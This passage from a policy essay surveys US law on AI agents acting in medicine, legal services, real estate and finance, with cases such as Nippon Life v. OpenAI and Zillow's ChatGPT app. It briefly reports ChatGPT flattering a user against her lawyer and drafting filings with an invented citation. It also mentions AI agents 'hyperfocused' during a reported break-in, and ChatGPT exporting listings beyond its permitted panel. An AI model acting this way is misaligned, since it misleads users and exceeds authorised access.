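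Laws on titles restrict much less. Oregon bars nonhuman entities from using titles such as "registered nurse", and California's AB 489 lets licensing boards act against AI products that present themselves as licensed professionals. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that laws on companion chatbots, which users talk to for company, commonly ban misrepresenting licensed services. Like the certification that Milton Friedman preferred to licensing, these laws restrict only the title. They protect patients who would trust a chatbot because they believed it was a nurse, but not those who know it is software and follow its bad advice.

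Human review rules are most common in health insurance. In August 2025, Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* counted six states that require a qualified professional to review a claim before an insurer rejects it. Legislators feared that insurers would use software to refuse care that patients needed. Most of these laws still allow AI to speed up approvals, so the human check applies where a mistake would deny someone treatment. An insurer's doctor could still sign denials in bulk. Arizona tries to prevent this by requiring the medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

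AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the day he vetoed SB 903, extends human review to treatment in California. Clinics must take reasonable steps to preserve a professional's independent judgement when AI informs care. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and its summary, *A.B. 1979* (2026), gives the aim as keeping decisions about care with licensed professionals. Of the boards that license those professionals, the Medical Board of California took a neutral position in its *Legislative Analysis* (2026), while the California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the bill in its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

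Politics also played a part. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven. This suggests that organised workers helped shape the law, as capture theory predicts, but it does not show that the law is bad for patients.

The law's main weakness as a safeguard is that its review duty covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices, but not companies that offer AI directly to consumers. A hospital may not let an AI system perform a doctor's task alone, even with specialists nearby to notice a mistake. The duty does not cover the agent on the parents' phone, although that agent may still violate other laws on unlicensed practice. Unlike SB 903, AB 1979 has no exception for FDA-authorised tools, so it is unclear how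 it applies to a system like IDx-DR.

Review also depends on whether the reviewer can disagree without being punished. A nurse who overrides the hospital's software may have to explain the delay to the manager who bought the software. AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation for such overrides, but Newsom vetoed it too. Nonalgorithmic reports his objection that the bill would have made the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. California clinicians therefore have a stronger right to independent judgement, but not the specific protection against retaliation in AB 2575.

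### Who may see the records

To renew the inhaler safely, an agent needs to know the daughter's diagnosis, her allergies and her other drugs. A clinic can search for records from other clinics and hospitals through exchange networks. The main national ones are Carequality and TEFCA, a federally backed framework. Whoever sends a query has to state its purpose, and the networks log it. Members generally have to answer queries for treatment, but they can often decline those for other purposes, such as an insurer's review. An AI company that doesn't treat patients cannot honestly claim a treatment purpose, so it needs a clinic as a partner or the patient's permission.

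The family can give that permission itself. Federal privacy law entitles patients to copies of their records, and certified records software must let an app the patient chooses retrieve them through a standard interface. A parent can usually authorise the agent to collect a young child's records this way, but may have to sign in to each clinic's system separately. The parents cannot approve the prescription themselves, even if they trust the agent.

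Federal law also prohibits information blocking, which means unreasonably interfering with the exchange or use of electronic health records. Software developers and exchange networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The prohibition has exceptions for privacy, security and preventing harm, because nobody can take back a medical record once it has leaked. Federal privacy law usually doesn't protect a record once a consumer app has collected it. In California, AB 1979 fills part of this gap by applying the state's medical confidentiality law to chatbots marketed for health.

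The exceptions also give a record holder a respectable reason to refuse a competitor. In 2024 Epic, the leading supplier of hospital records software, cut off some customers of Particle Health, a company that retrieves records for other health businesses. Epic alleged that those customers had claimed a treatment purpose while using the records for something else, and said one appeared to be looking for people who might join lawsuits. Particle sued in federal court in New York that September, arguing that Epic was using privacy as a pretext to protect its own product for insurers. In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed some of the claims but let the core monopolisation claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whose account was right. Both could be partly right, since Epic can profit from shutting out a customer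 that did misuse patients' records.

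## The rules in law: who may advise, sign and appear in court

The family's former landlord still has their deposit. The father wants the AI agent to tell him whether he has a claim, write to the landlord, and sue if the letter fails. He doesn't need to go through an intermediary like a pharmacist to get legal advice, so the agent can start at once. The legal profession's rules cover who may give advice, sign court papers, and speak to the judge.

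### What counts as practising law

Each state defines the practice of law through statutes and decisions of its highest court, and many of the definitions are vague. They usually cover applying the law to one person's facts, drafting documents that affect legal rights, and representing someone in court. New York's definition includes "the rendering of legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients", a phrase from the state's highest court that the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit repeated in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). New York courts can hold a nonlawyer in contempt for practising law, and the state's attorney general can sue a person or company for doing so.

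Anyone may give general information about the law, so an agent may tell a tenant how long landlords in his state have to return a deposit. If it then reads his lease, works out that the landlord owes him $900 and tells him to sue, it is giving legal advice, because it is applying the law to his facts. Even help with a form can count as advice. A New York trial court held that a paralegal had practised law illegally by using "independent judgment" to help a client fill one in without a lawyer's supervision.

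This distinction suits books, which contain the same words for every reader. A chatbot can answer the general question and the personal one in a single conversation. The personal answer is more useful to the father, but a wrong one is more likely to hurt him because he has less reason to look further.

The history of these laws suggests that they were meant both to protect litigants and to serve lawyers' own interests. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts that many states once let almost anyone practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution extended the privilege to every voter. Illinois was stricter, and in 1841 its supreme court rejected a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, explaining that the licensing law protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In 1917 Illinois banned corporations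 from providing legal services to customers. By then companies were competing with lawyers for routine work outside court, so lawyers stood to gain from the ban.

### Signing, appearing and owning a firm

If the father sues in California, his lawyer must sign the complaint, or he must sign it himself if he has no lawyer (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Whoever presents the complaint certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims have a basis in law and that evidence supports them or is likely to. The court can penalise a person who breaks this rule. An AI agent cannot sign because it is neither a lawyer nor a party.

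The father can sign, because people may represent themselves and the laws on unauthorized practice exempt them. The agent can therefore write the whole complaint, and the court will treat it as the father's. Pierga (2026) reports in *GPT, Esquire* that self-represented litigants brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

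Signing the complaint makes the father answerable for it but doesn't help him find the agent's legal errors. The landlord's lawyer or the judge may find them, but only after spending time on the case. A bad court filing therefore burdens other people in a way that a bad letter usually does not.

The father must also speak for himself at the hearing or hire a lawyer. Pierga reports that in March 2025, a man representing himself before New York appeal judges played a video in which a human-looking AI avatar began his argument. The judges stopped the video immediately and rebuked him for not having told them about the avatar.

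Confidentiality is another reason to use a lawyer. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, describes two court decisions of 10 February 2026. In New York, Judge Rakoff held that prosecutors could see documents a criminal defendant had made with a consumer version of Anthropic's Claude. His reasons were that Claude is not a licensed professional with duties to a client, its terms allowed disclosure to third parties, and the defendant had not used it at his lawyer's direction. In Michigan, Magistrate Judge Patti protected materials that a plaintiff representing herself had prepared with ChatGPT's help. The father's position is closer to that plaintiff's, but he cannot be sure that another court would follow the Michigan decision.

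If the landlord is a company, federal courts and most state courts require it to appear through a lawyer, although small claims courts often make an exception. The company may use the same AI agent as the father to draft its defence, but a lawyer has to sign it.

Most states also forbid non-lawyers to own a law firm or share in its fees. The ban is meant to stop investors from pressing lawyers to neglect their clients. It also prevents an AI company from hiring lawyers to check its agent's work and selling the result to the public as legal advice. Arizona abolished its ban in 2020, and Utah has relaxed its own in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that suspends chosen rules for named firms.

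### Software before chatbots

Courts considered whether software could practise law long before ChatGPT. Quicken Family Lawyer, a program sold in shops in the 1990s, offered more than a hundred legal forms. It asked users questions, suggested documents and adapted them to the answers. A Texas committee that polices the unauthorised practice of law sued the maker, Parsons Technology, and in January 1999 a federal judge banned the program's sale in the state. The judge reasoned that the program did more than a book of blank forms because it helped users choose and customise a document.

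The ban lasted only a few months. The Texas legislature changed the definition of practising law to exclude software that carries a clear and conspicuous notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then set the judgment aside. The exclusion is worded broadly enough that an AI company could try to rely on it today. Because it depends on the notice, a carelessly made product can also qualify.

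In *Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011), Missouri customers had answered an online questionnaire, and LegalZoom's software used the answers to produce a will or another document, which employees checked for things like spelling and completeness. The company compared itself to a publisher of do-it-yourself kits, which Missouri allowed. A federal judge rejected the comparison because the buyer of a kit fills in the form, whereas LegalZoom prepared the document for the customer. The parties settled before trial, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning. LegalZoom continued to operate and later brought an antitrust suit against North Carolina's bar.

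Both judges considered how much of the choosing and drafting the product did for its user. An AI agent that selects the claim, writes the complaint and plans the next motion does far more than either product, so the judges' reasoning would count against it. But neither decision lasted long enough to establish how the law treats software.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The first prominent test for chatbots began on 4 March 2026, when Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. The facts below are Nippon's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and released the insurer from further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her the release prevented it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was "gaslighting" her. The chatbot's answer was yes, so she dismissed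 her lawyers and asked it to write a motion to reopen the case.

The court denied the motion on 13 February 2025. According to the National Law Review, she had started another lawsuit the day before. Kalish counts two lawsuits and more than 60 filings, which contained an invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of Nippon's lawyers.

Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* says Nippon also seeks a permanent injunction against ChatGPT giving individuals legal advice. The injunction would affect far more people than the damages, including tenants who have good claims but can't afford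 a lawyer.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. In a passage quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the company denied that ChatGPT is a person or has "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". The case was still pending when Kalish wrote in October.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself, because the same filings praise ChatGPT for helping people who represent themselves. The two positions are compatible, since a book of legal forms can be useful without knowing anything. OpenAI's argument is strongest against the claims of interference and abuse of process, because both depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Nippon replied that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, as shown by how it trained the model. Nippon also cited OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which described OpenAI's agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. That report is weak evidence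 about a chatbot that answered Dela Torre more than a year earlier.

The licensing claim depends less on intent. Kalish thinks a friend who gave the same help without a licence would clearly have broken the law. Pierga reaches a similar view using a Minnesota test under which someone becomes a lawyer's client if a reasonable person would rely on the advice. But Nippon relied on the Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish considers the 1917 ban on corporations practising law the obvious fit, and Nippon did not invoke it. A ruling against Nippon on this claim may therefore do little to clarify whether the corporate ban applies.

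Kahana argues that the case is really about a defective product. The court would then ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm and prevented it with a reasonable alternative design, and would not have to decide whether a machine can practise law. Kahana suggests built-in refusals to draw legal conclusions about a user's own case, warnings about missing facts such as the local court's rules, and independent vetting before release. OpenAI's policies already prohibit tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement, but Kahana regards a prohibition in the terms of service as a disclaimer rather than a safeguard.

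The clear advantage of the product approach is that a claim requires a defect that caused harm, whereas an unlicensed adviser breaks the law even when the advice is perfect. Courts would have to look at how often a chatbot makes errors and how much harm they cause, so a company could reduce its liability by reducing its errors.

Nippon would find it difficult to use, however, because its loss consists mainly of legal costs, and Illinois generally does not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss. Kahana's refusals would also put the line between information and advice into code. The father's agent would stop where it became useful to him, whether or not its answer was right.

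A licensing rule might not have protected Dela Torre either. She already had a licensed lawyer, whose advice the court's ruling supported, but she preferred the chatbot's answer. The judge stopped the settled case from being reopened, but Nippon had to pay for its defence in the meantime.

### Is legal advice protected speech?

AI companies may also argue that a ban on legal advice violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent concerns human volunteers. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train people without law degrees to give free advice to New Yorkers sued by debt collectors. The volunteers would have told defendants which boxes to tick on the state's one-page answer form, which includes legal terms such as "laches" and "unconscionable". Between 70% and 90% of defendants never respond and lose automatically, even though many of the claims have no merit. One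 volunteer, a pastor in the South Bronx, collected 114 signatures from people who wanted his help.

Upsolve won a temporary order in 2022, but the Second Circuit overturned it in September 2025. The court agreed that the licensing law restricts speech, but held that the state had to meet only an intermediate standard of justification because the law treats advice to debtors and creditors alike, whatever its message. On 6 March 2026 Judge Kaplan ruled that New York met that standard. In extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he says that Upsolve may post its whole training guide online, including when to use each defence, but may not advise a specific person about their own case, because people are most likely to believe bad advice and be harmed by it in that setting.

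If it is legal to post the guide but not to apply it for a reader, a chatbot that helps a debtor fill in the form looks more like the banned volunteer than the guide. Its maker would also have to show that the chatbot's output is protected speech, which courts have not settled. AI agents might also draft court papers or appear in court, and the Second Circuit expressly left open whether its reasoning extends to those activities.

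According to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*, civil legal services organisations and consumer law experts supported the state, while the NAACP, the National Center for Access to Justice and libertarian groups supported Upsolve. Legal aid lawyers do not charge these defendants, so fees do not explain their position. But defendants without a volunteer usually get no help, and Judge Kaplan's ruling did not require New York to prove that help from a volunteer is worse than none.

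The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit*, 2026), but Upsolve has returned to the Second Circuit. Berry and Greenberg (2026) filed a supporting brief there in June, in *Upsolve v. James*, for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Suderman (2026), writing for the law firm that represents Upsolve, says that the Supreme Court's 8–1 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* strengthened protection for speech at work.

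### Rules written with AI in mind

Regulators can act against an AI lawyer without proving that it practises law. DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2023 it planned to feed a defendant arguments through an earpiece in traffic court, but dropped the plan after, according to its chief executive, state bars threatened him with prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, later accused the company of false advertising, alleging that it had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The final order, in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also barred the company from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer, a requirement a company could meet by testing its product or promising less.

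When Nippon sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* links the bill to the lawsuit, but a right for users to sue would not obviously help Nippon, which received the filings, and Dela Torre, as the ChatGPT user, would have a better claim.

California instead regulated lawyers through SB 574, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Under the law, an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". Attorneys must take reasonable steps to check AI output, keep confidential information out of systems that others can access, and tell the court when they have used AI in a document. A responsible attorney must personally verify every citation before it is filed. Arbitrators, private judges hired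 by the parties to settle disputes, may not delegate any part of their decisions to AI.

California's SB 574 passed both chambers unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) says the bill responds to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges relied carelessly on faulty AI output. Much of the law repeats existing duties. For example, the American Bar Association had already told lawyers in 2024 to review AI output before relying on it.

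The section on AI does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law". An agent that files a motion no lawyer has read would surely violate the ban, and a lawyer who checks every line of an AI draft would probably comply. It is less clear whether a lawyer complies if an agent chooses the legal strategy and the lawyer approves it after a quick look. The citation rule is much clearer because it depends on whether the lawyer looked up the case.

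These duties apply to attorneys and not to the father, who can file an AI-written complaint without disclosing that AI wrote it. He still has the ordinary duty of reasonable inquiry that comes with presenting a complaint. California's checks are therefore stricter for attorneys than for people without one, who are less able to spot a mistake.

### Paying to read the law

An agent also needs legal materials. Court opinions are free of copyright, but lawyers often search them through Westlaw, a subscription database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of each legal point in an opinion, and link them to the relevant passages.

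ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search system for lawyers that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote roughly 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages labelled by how well they answered it. The writers based the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued, and a trial judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

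The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that the copying was not fair use because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and hoped to replace Westlaw. The judge also noted that Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool. In a filing that Law360 quotes, ROSS had objected that a judge's sentence should not become private property when an editor copies it from an opinion. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, a group that supports wider access to written work, also thinks the court got this wrong. There are only so many ways to state a rule of law accurately, so a copyright in one of them can restrict use of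 the rule itself.

The decision may hinder new legal AI less than it hindered ROSS, which is now defunct, because the opinions remain free to use and a modern model can summarise them without Westlaw's headnotes. The same court was more generous to UpCodes, which publishes building codes online. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, 2026) reports that in April the court refused to block the company's use of copyrighted technical standards while a lawsuit continued.

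Other court records cost money. State courts set their own prices. PACER, the federal courts' online system, charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents, and waives the bill for anyone who spends $30 or less in a quarter. The father would probably pay nothing to look up a federal case. A developer who wanted a million ten-page briefs, to study which arguments succeed, would pay $1 million. Volunteers run a free archive of documents that PACER users have already bought, but it is incomplete.

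These charges and copyrights do not screen for competence, since a careless company can buy the same records as a careful one. They can even make an agent less safe, because an agent relying on an old case has to know whether a later court overruled it, and the best-known services for checking that belong to Westlaw and its main rival, Lexis.

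## The rules in real estate: broker licences and control of listing data

The parents do not need a licence to look for or buy a house. Every US state licenses real estate brokers, but the typical statute covers only people who are paid to act for somebody else. California's, for example, covers anyone who buys, sells or negotiates property for others in return for compensation. Salespeople, whom most customers call real estate agents, hold a lesser licence and must work under a broker. Texas requires 180 hours of classes for that licence, while Massachusetts requires 40.

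Owners who sell their own homes are exempt from broker licensing, and buyers who negotiate for themselves don't need a licence because they aren't acting for anyone else. An AI agent that the parents run can therefore search public websites, compare recent sale prices, email questions to the seller's broker, arrange viewings and draft an offer for the parents to sign. It can also negotiate, as long as the law treats it as the parents' tool.

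It is less clear whether the company that supplies the AI agent is negotiating for others for pay. A flat subscription looks like the price of software because the parents owe it whether or not they buy a house, but a fee due when the sale closes looks like a commission. In many states, an unlicensed person cannot sue to collect a commission. In 2004 a federal judge ruled that California could not require ForSaleByOwner.com, a site where owners advertised their homes, to hold a licence while exempting newspapers that printed the same kind of advertisement. That ruling concerned publishing, so it would not clearly help a company whose software negotiates.

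A broker offers some protections that an AI agent does not. Brokers owe legal duties to their clients, must keep clients' money separate from their own, and can lose their licences. Many states also run funds that compensate customers whom a broker has cheated. But a licence does not stop a broker from letting a buyer pay too much, and a buyer's broker who earns a percentage of the price has little reason to bargain hard.

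### The other parties to a sale

Even if the parents do without a broker, several other parties will check the sale before the house is securely theirs.

| Party | What it checks | What it can miss | Why buyers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title insurer | Public records, for the true owner and for unpaid mortgages, tax debts and other claims on the house | Forgeries and claims that are not in the records, though the policy may cover the loss | Nearly all mortgage lenders insist on it |
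| Settlement agent (a lawyer in some states) | Signatures, repayment of the seller's mortgage, and who receives the money | Whether the price is fair | Lenders and sellers want a neutral party to hold the money |
| Notary | The signer's identity and willingness to sign | Whether the terms of the document make sense | A deed or mortgage generally needs a notary's certificate before it can go on record |
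| County recorder | The form of the deed, including names, property description and fees | Whether the seller owned the house | Buyers who do not record a deed can lose the house to a later buyer who does |

Some of these parties are easier to avoid than others. A cash buyer can skip title insurance. Iowa bans its sale and runs a state guarantee programme instead. An AI agent can order the title search and book the notary, but the seller must personally acknowledge the deed, and the parents must personally acknowledge their mortgage. Most states now let people acknowledge documents by video.

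These checks are meant to prevent someone from paying a person who does not own the house, a severe error that is nearly impossible to reverse. Fraudsters pose as owners, especially of vacant land, and could easily fool an AI agent that arranged everything by email. A notary who examines the seller's identity document might catch the fraud. None of the four parties would notice if the AI agent had missed a defect in the house, such as a leaking roof.

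### How a listing reaches a website

A seller who hires a broker signs a listing agreement. The broker then enters the house into the local multiple listing service (MLS), with the price, photographs, a description and private notes for other brokers. The MLS can fine members who enter false or outdated information.

In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Senator Elizabeth Warren describes the members as dues-paying brokers and salespeople.

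Most brokers' websites get their listings through a programme called Internet Data Exchange (IDX). Each participating broker lets the others display its listings and gets the same right in return. The MLS sends participants a data feed that leaves out the private notes and any home whose seller has asked to keep it off the internet. Zillow, the home-search site, can receive these feeds because it is also a licensed broker and an MLS member.

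The National Association of Realtors (NAR), the main trade group, writes the national IDX policy. The policy's central requirement, quoted in Real Estate News' *Zillow’s ChatGPT integration forces industry reckoning* (2025), is that every display be under the "actual and apparent control" of the participating broker. A broker has actual control if they decide which listings appear and how. They have apparent control if a reasonable consumer would understand that the display is the broker's.

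### Zillow's app inside ChatGPT

On 6 October 2025, Zillow announced an app that works inside ChatGPT. A user who has added it can ask for homes in a given city and price range. ChatGPT interprets the request and calls a Zillow server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. The server returns matching listings, which appear in a Zillow-branded panel in the conversation. The user goes to Zillow to request a tour or contact a broker.

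Victor Lund, co-chief executive of a consultancy that advises MLSs, made the most detailed case that this breaks the rules. In *Zillow’s ChatGPT app tests the long-standing broker control principle central to IDX*, he argues that the listings appear on OpenAI's web address, which no broker controls, and that people who use the app think of themselves as using ChatGPT.

Lund bases the argument on earlier disputes. When Realogy and other franchise companies asked to show IDX listings on their national websites, the industry refused because the brands were not member brokers. RE/MAX got around this by passing each search to a local broker's site. Brokers may show listings on their own Facebook pages, as long as Facebook cannot copy the data. Microsoft's Bing once showed listings from Zillow and two other sites on a Microsoft page, but the industry's objections ended the experiment or forced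 a redesign.

Zillow replies that it has "100% control over the app experience". It chooses which fields appear, does not send OpenAI a feed of MLS data, and has agreed with OpenAI that listings will not be used to train AI. It considers the app an extension of its website and mobile apps, and NAR's policy already allows display in mobile apps.

The control requirement has two parts, actual and apparent control, and each side relies on a different one. Zillow chooses the fields and layout, which is good evidence of actual control. Lund's objection is strongest on apparent control, but it depends on a guess about what consumers believe, and the panel does carry Zillow's name.

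When a Real Estate News reporter searched for homes in Orlando and then asked for the data behind the map, ChatGPT produced a file of 100 listings with addresses, prices and coordinates. Real Estate News published the prompts and answers, which cast doubt on Zillow's claim that ChatGPT cannot use listings outside the Zillow panel. The listing details were already public, so the sellers lost little privacy. The file matters more to multiple listing services (MLSs), because a business that could gather listings this way in bulk would not need to license a feed.

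NAR told each MLS to make its own assessment of Zillow's ChatGPT app, according to RISMedia's *NAR Defers on Zillow ChatGPT App, Says MLSs Can Assess, Enforce* (2025). It suggested checking whether data was going to an unauthorised party, whether the broker kept control, and whether the display met local disclosure requirements. WAV Group, Lund's consultancy, counts more than 580 MLSs. Canopy MLS in North Carolina told Real Estate News that the app complied, while several others were still investigating and many would not comment. The same app could therefore be acceptable in one region and a breach of contract in another, and an AI agent that relied on it might lose access to listings in part of the country even if its own behaviour did not change.

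Without waiting for an answer, Redfin launched a ChatGPT app in February 2026 and Realtor.com followed in March, according to WAV Group. The firm calls such integrations a clear breach and urges MLSs to use their strongest sanction, suspending the data feed. Lund would prefer MLSs to run their own MCP servers, which would let every broker reach AI users on equal terms. This arrangement would also give MLSs, which are WAV Group's customers, control over AI tools' access to listing data.

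### The Chicago cut-off

An MLS suspended Zillow's feed in May 2026 over private listings rather than AI. Compass, the largest US brokerage, markets some homes within its own network before advertising them widely. In April 2025 Zillow announced that it would refuse such listings. To appear on Zillow, a home must be on the MLS within a day of being publicly marketed, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Judge rejects Compass request to block Zillow’s private listing rule*. Compass sued, but failed to get an order blocking the policy in February 2026 and dropped the case on 18 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Compass Drops Lawsuit Over Zillow’s Home-Listing Rules* (2026) reports.

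According to a court filing cited in Real Estate News' *Judge grants Zillow’s request to reinstate MRED listing feeds* (2026), Compass's chief executive, Robert Reffkin, had also asked several MLSs to end Zillow's listing feeds. One of them was Midwest Real Estate Data (MRED), which runs the Chicago MLS. In April 2026 MRED opened its private listing network to brokers nationwide, with Compass as the first partner. It then warned Zillow that it would lose MRED's data unless it displayed certain Compass listings across the country.

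Zillow refused and sued both companies, alleging a conspiracy. On 20 May, MRED blocked Zillow from data on 43,000 properties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Zillow Listings Disappear After Local Group Yanks Data* (2026). MRED said Zillow was giving up 99.98% of its listings because it disliked how brokers had marketed the other 0.02%. Of 43,000 properties, 0.02% is about nine, the same as the number of Compass listings MRED had outside Illinois.

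The cut-off immediately reduced what buyers could find on Zillow, where RISMedia found about 5,000 Chicago-area listings afterwards. MRED said that continuing to display its data violated Zillow's licence and copyright law. An AI agent that used only Zillow that day would have searched a fraction of the market and might have presented the results as everything for sale.

Two days later Judge John Tharp ordered MRED to "immediately restore" access. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Reclaims Listing Data After Chicago Group Cuts Access* (2026) reports that the order was to last 14 days. The order also barred Zillow from applying its policy in any ZIP code where MRED had had a listing in the past year, so Zillow had to show the disputed homes. All three companies claimed victory.

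Zillow and MRED disagreed partly over which listings a website may filter out. Display rules allow filters based on objective criteria, such as price or location. Aufenkamp (2026), in *Industry Decoded with Nick Aufenkamp*, reports that MRED does not count a listing's status among these criteria. Zillow accused MRED of changing the rules to defeat Zillow's policy, but MRED said it had only clarified rules more than a decade old.

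On 15 September Tharp refused a longer order, ended the temporary one and sent Zillow's dispute with MRED to arbitration. He reasoned that Zillow could keep its feed by not enforcing its ban (Claims Journal, *Zillow Loses Antitrust Battle Over Chicago Area Listing Feed*, 2026). He also found too little evidence of a conspiracy or monopoly power (Williams, *Zillow-MRED Ruling Leaves Questions as Parties Mull Next Steps*, 2026). Zillow had complained repeatedly about lost transparency, but Tharp wrote that transparency "is not, standing alone, a goal of the antitrust laws". The ruling therefore left open whether private listings are good for buyers. Zillow's claims against Compass are on hold during the arbitration. The day after the ruling, Zillow was considering an appeal and denied banning any MRED listings, while a source close to MRED said MRED was ready to cut the feed again.

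Other MLSs have taken the opposite side from MRED. *Court Report* (Sin, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit that CRMLS, a California MLS, filed against Compass in October. Compass had threatened to sue CRMLS over its requirement that brokers submit listings for the homes they market publicly, and CRMLS wants a judge to declare its rules lawful. It accuses Compass of wanting everyone else's listings while withholding its own. Unlock MLS in Texas rejected a similar demand from Compass and pointed out that Compass had praised its rules in March. Compass has thus supported an MLS's control over data in Chicago and attacked it in California and Texas, and each position has helped it market homes privately.

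### What harm the data gate prevents

MLSs and their supporters defend control of listing data on grounds of privacy, accuracy and consent. The privacy argument is convincing for the notes brokers write for one another, which may reveal when a house is empty and how to open the door. It makes sense to limit those notes to identifiable members who can lose their access. But privacy does not justify withholding the public part of a listing, which anyone can read on a website.

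Accuracy also matters, and a live feed is the best way to keep an AI agent from sending the parents to see a house that sold last week. Lund explains that ChatGPT can already answer questions about homes from pages that Bing has indexed, without any MLS licence. If MLSs shut down the licensed apps, AI systems may rely more on those older copies, and their answers will probably get worse.

WAV Group objects that neither the sellers nor their brokers agreed to have listings appear in ChatGPT. Most people who advertise a home want as many buyers as possible to see it, and those who don't can already keep it off the internet. An MLS could give sellers a separate choice about AI services without blocking everyone else's listings.

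Withholding listings can do harm too. According to Warren's letter, private networks can hide how long a home has been for sale and whether its price has fallen, which appraisers and mortgage lenders need to know. The letter also cites a finding that homes sold outside the MLS in 2023 and 2024 typically sold for $4,975 less. Zillow produced that figure, and homes that sell privately may differ from others in ways that affect the price. Still, a rule that makes brokers share listings plausibly helps buyers and is easier to defend than a rule about which websites may show them.

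Each side also has money at stake. Zillow needs complete listings because it earns much of its revenue from brokers who pay to reach its visitors. It has promoted the ChatGPT app as a route to more than 800 million weekly users. Compass can collect both sides of the commission when it finds a buyer within its own network. MRED gains dues-paying members, and Compass subsidizes the dues of some of them, according to the letter on the Senate Banking Committee site.

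In Real Estate News, brokers who objected to the ChatGPT app complained about permission and unequal access. None cited a buyer misled by the app, and the display rules would do little for such a buyer. An MLS can verify that a listing names the right broker and that the website has a licence, but neither check would reveal that an AI agent had recommended an overpriced house. A chatbot with a licensed feed can satisfy the rules even if its advice is careless, but a family cannot get a feed for an AI agent it runs for itself, however careful that agent is.

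## The rules in finance: registration, identity checks and access to accounts

The parents need an account at a bank in the new state and plan to sell some shares to fund it. Finance has as many restrictions as medicine, but most of them apply to companies. A company with the right registration can let a program choose a customer's investments, whereas a clinic in most states cannot let one prescribe an inhaler. AI agents have therefore reached ordinary customers sooner in finance than in medicine. In September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood offered AI trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, from buying $200 of Ford shares to running a trading strategy overnight.

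### Opening an account and holding money

A US bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before it opens an account. It must also verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, for example by checking a passport. Brokerages follow a similar rule. The customer has to be a human or a legal entity such as a company, so an AI agent cannot own the account, though it can fill in the form. Setting up a company for the agent would not help much, because banks generally have to identify a company's main owners and one individual who controls it.

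Identity checks give investigators a person to look for when someone launders or steals money, but they depend heavily on the bank's diligence. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Among other failures, it had not stopped a network that laundered more than $470 million through its branches and gave employees gift cards. Even a perfect identity check on a customer would not reveal whether the customer's AI agent is about to send a house deposit to the wrong account.

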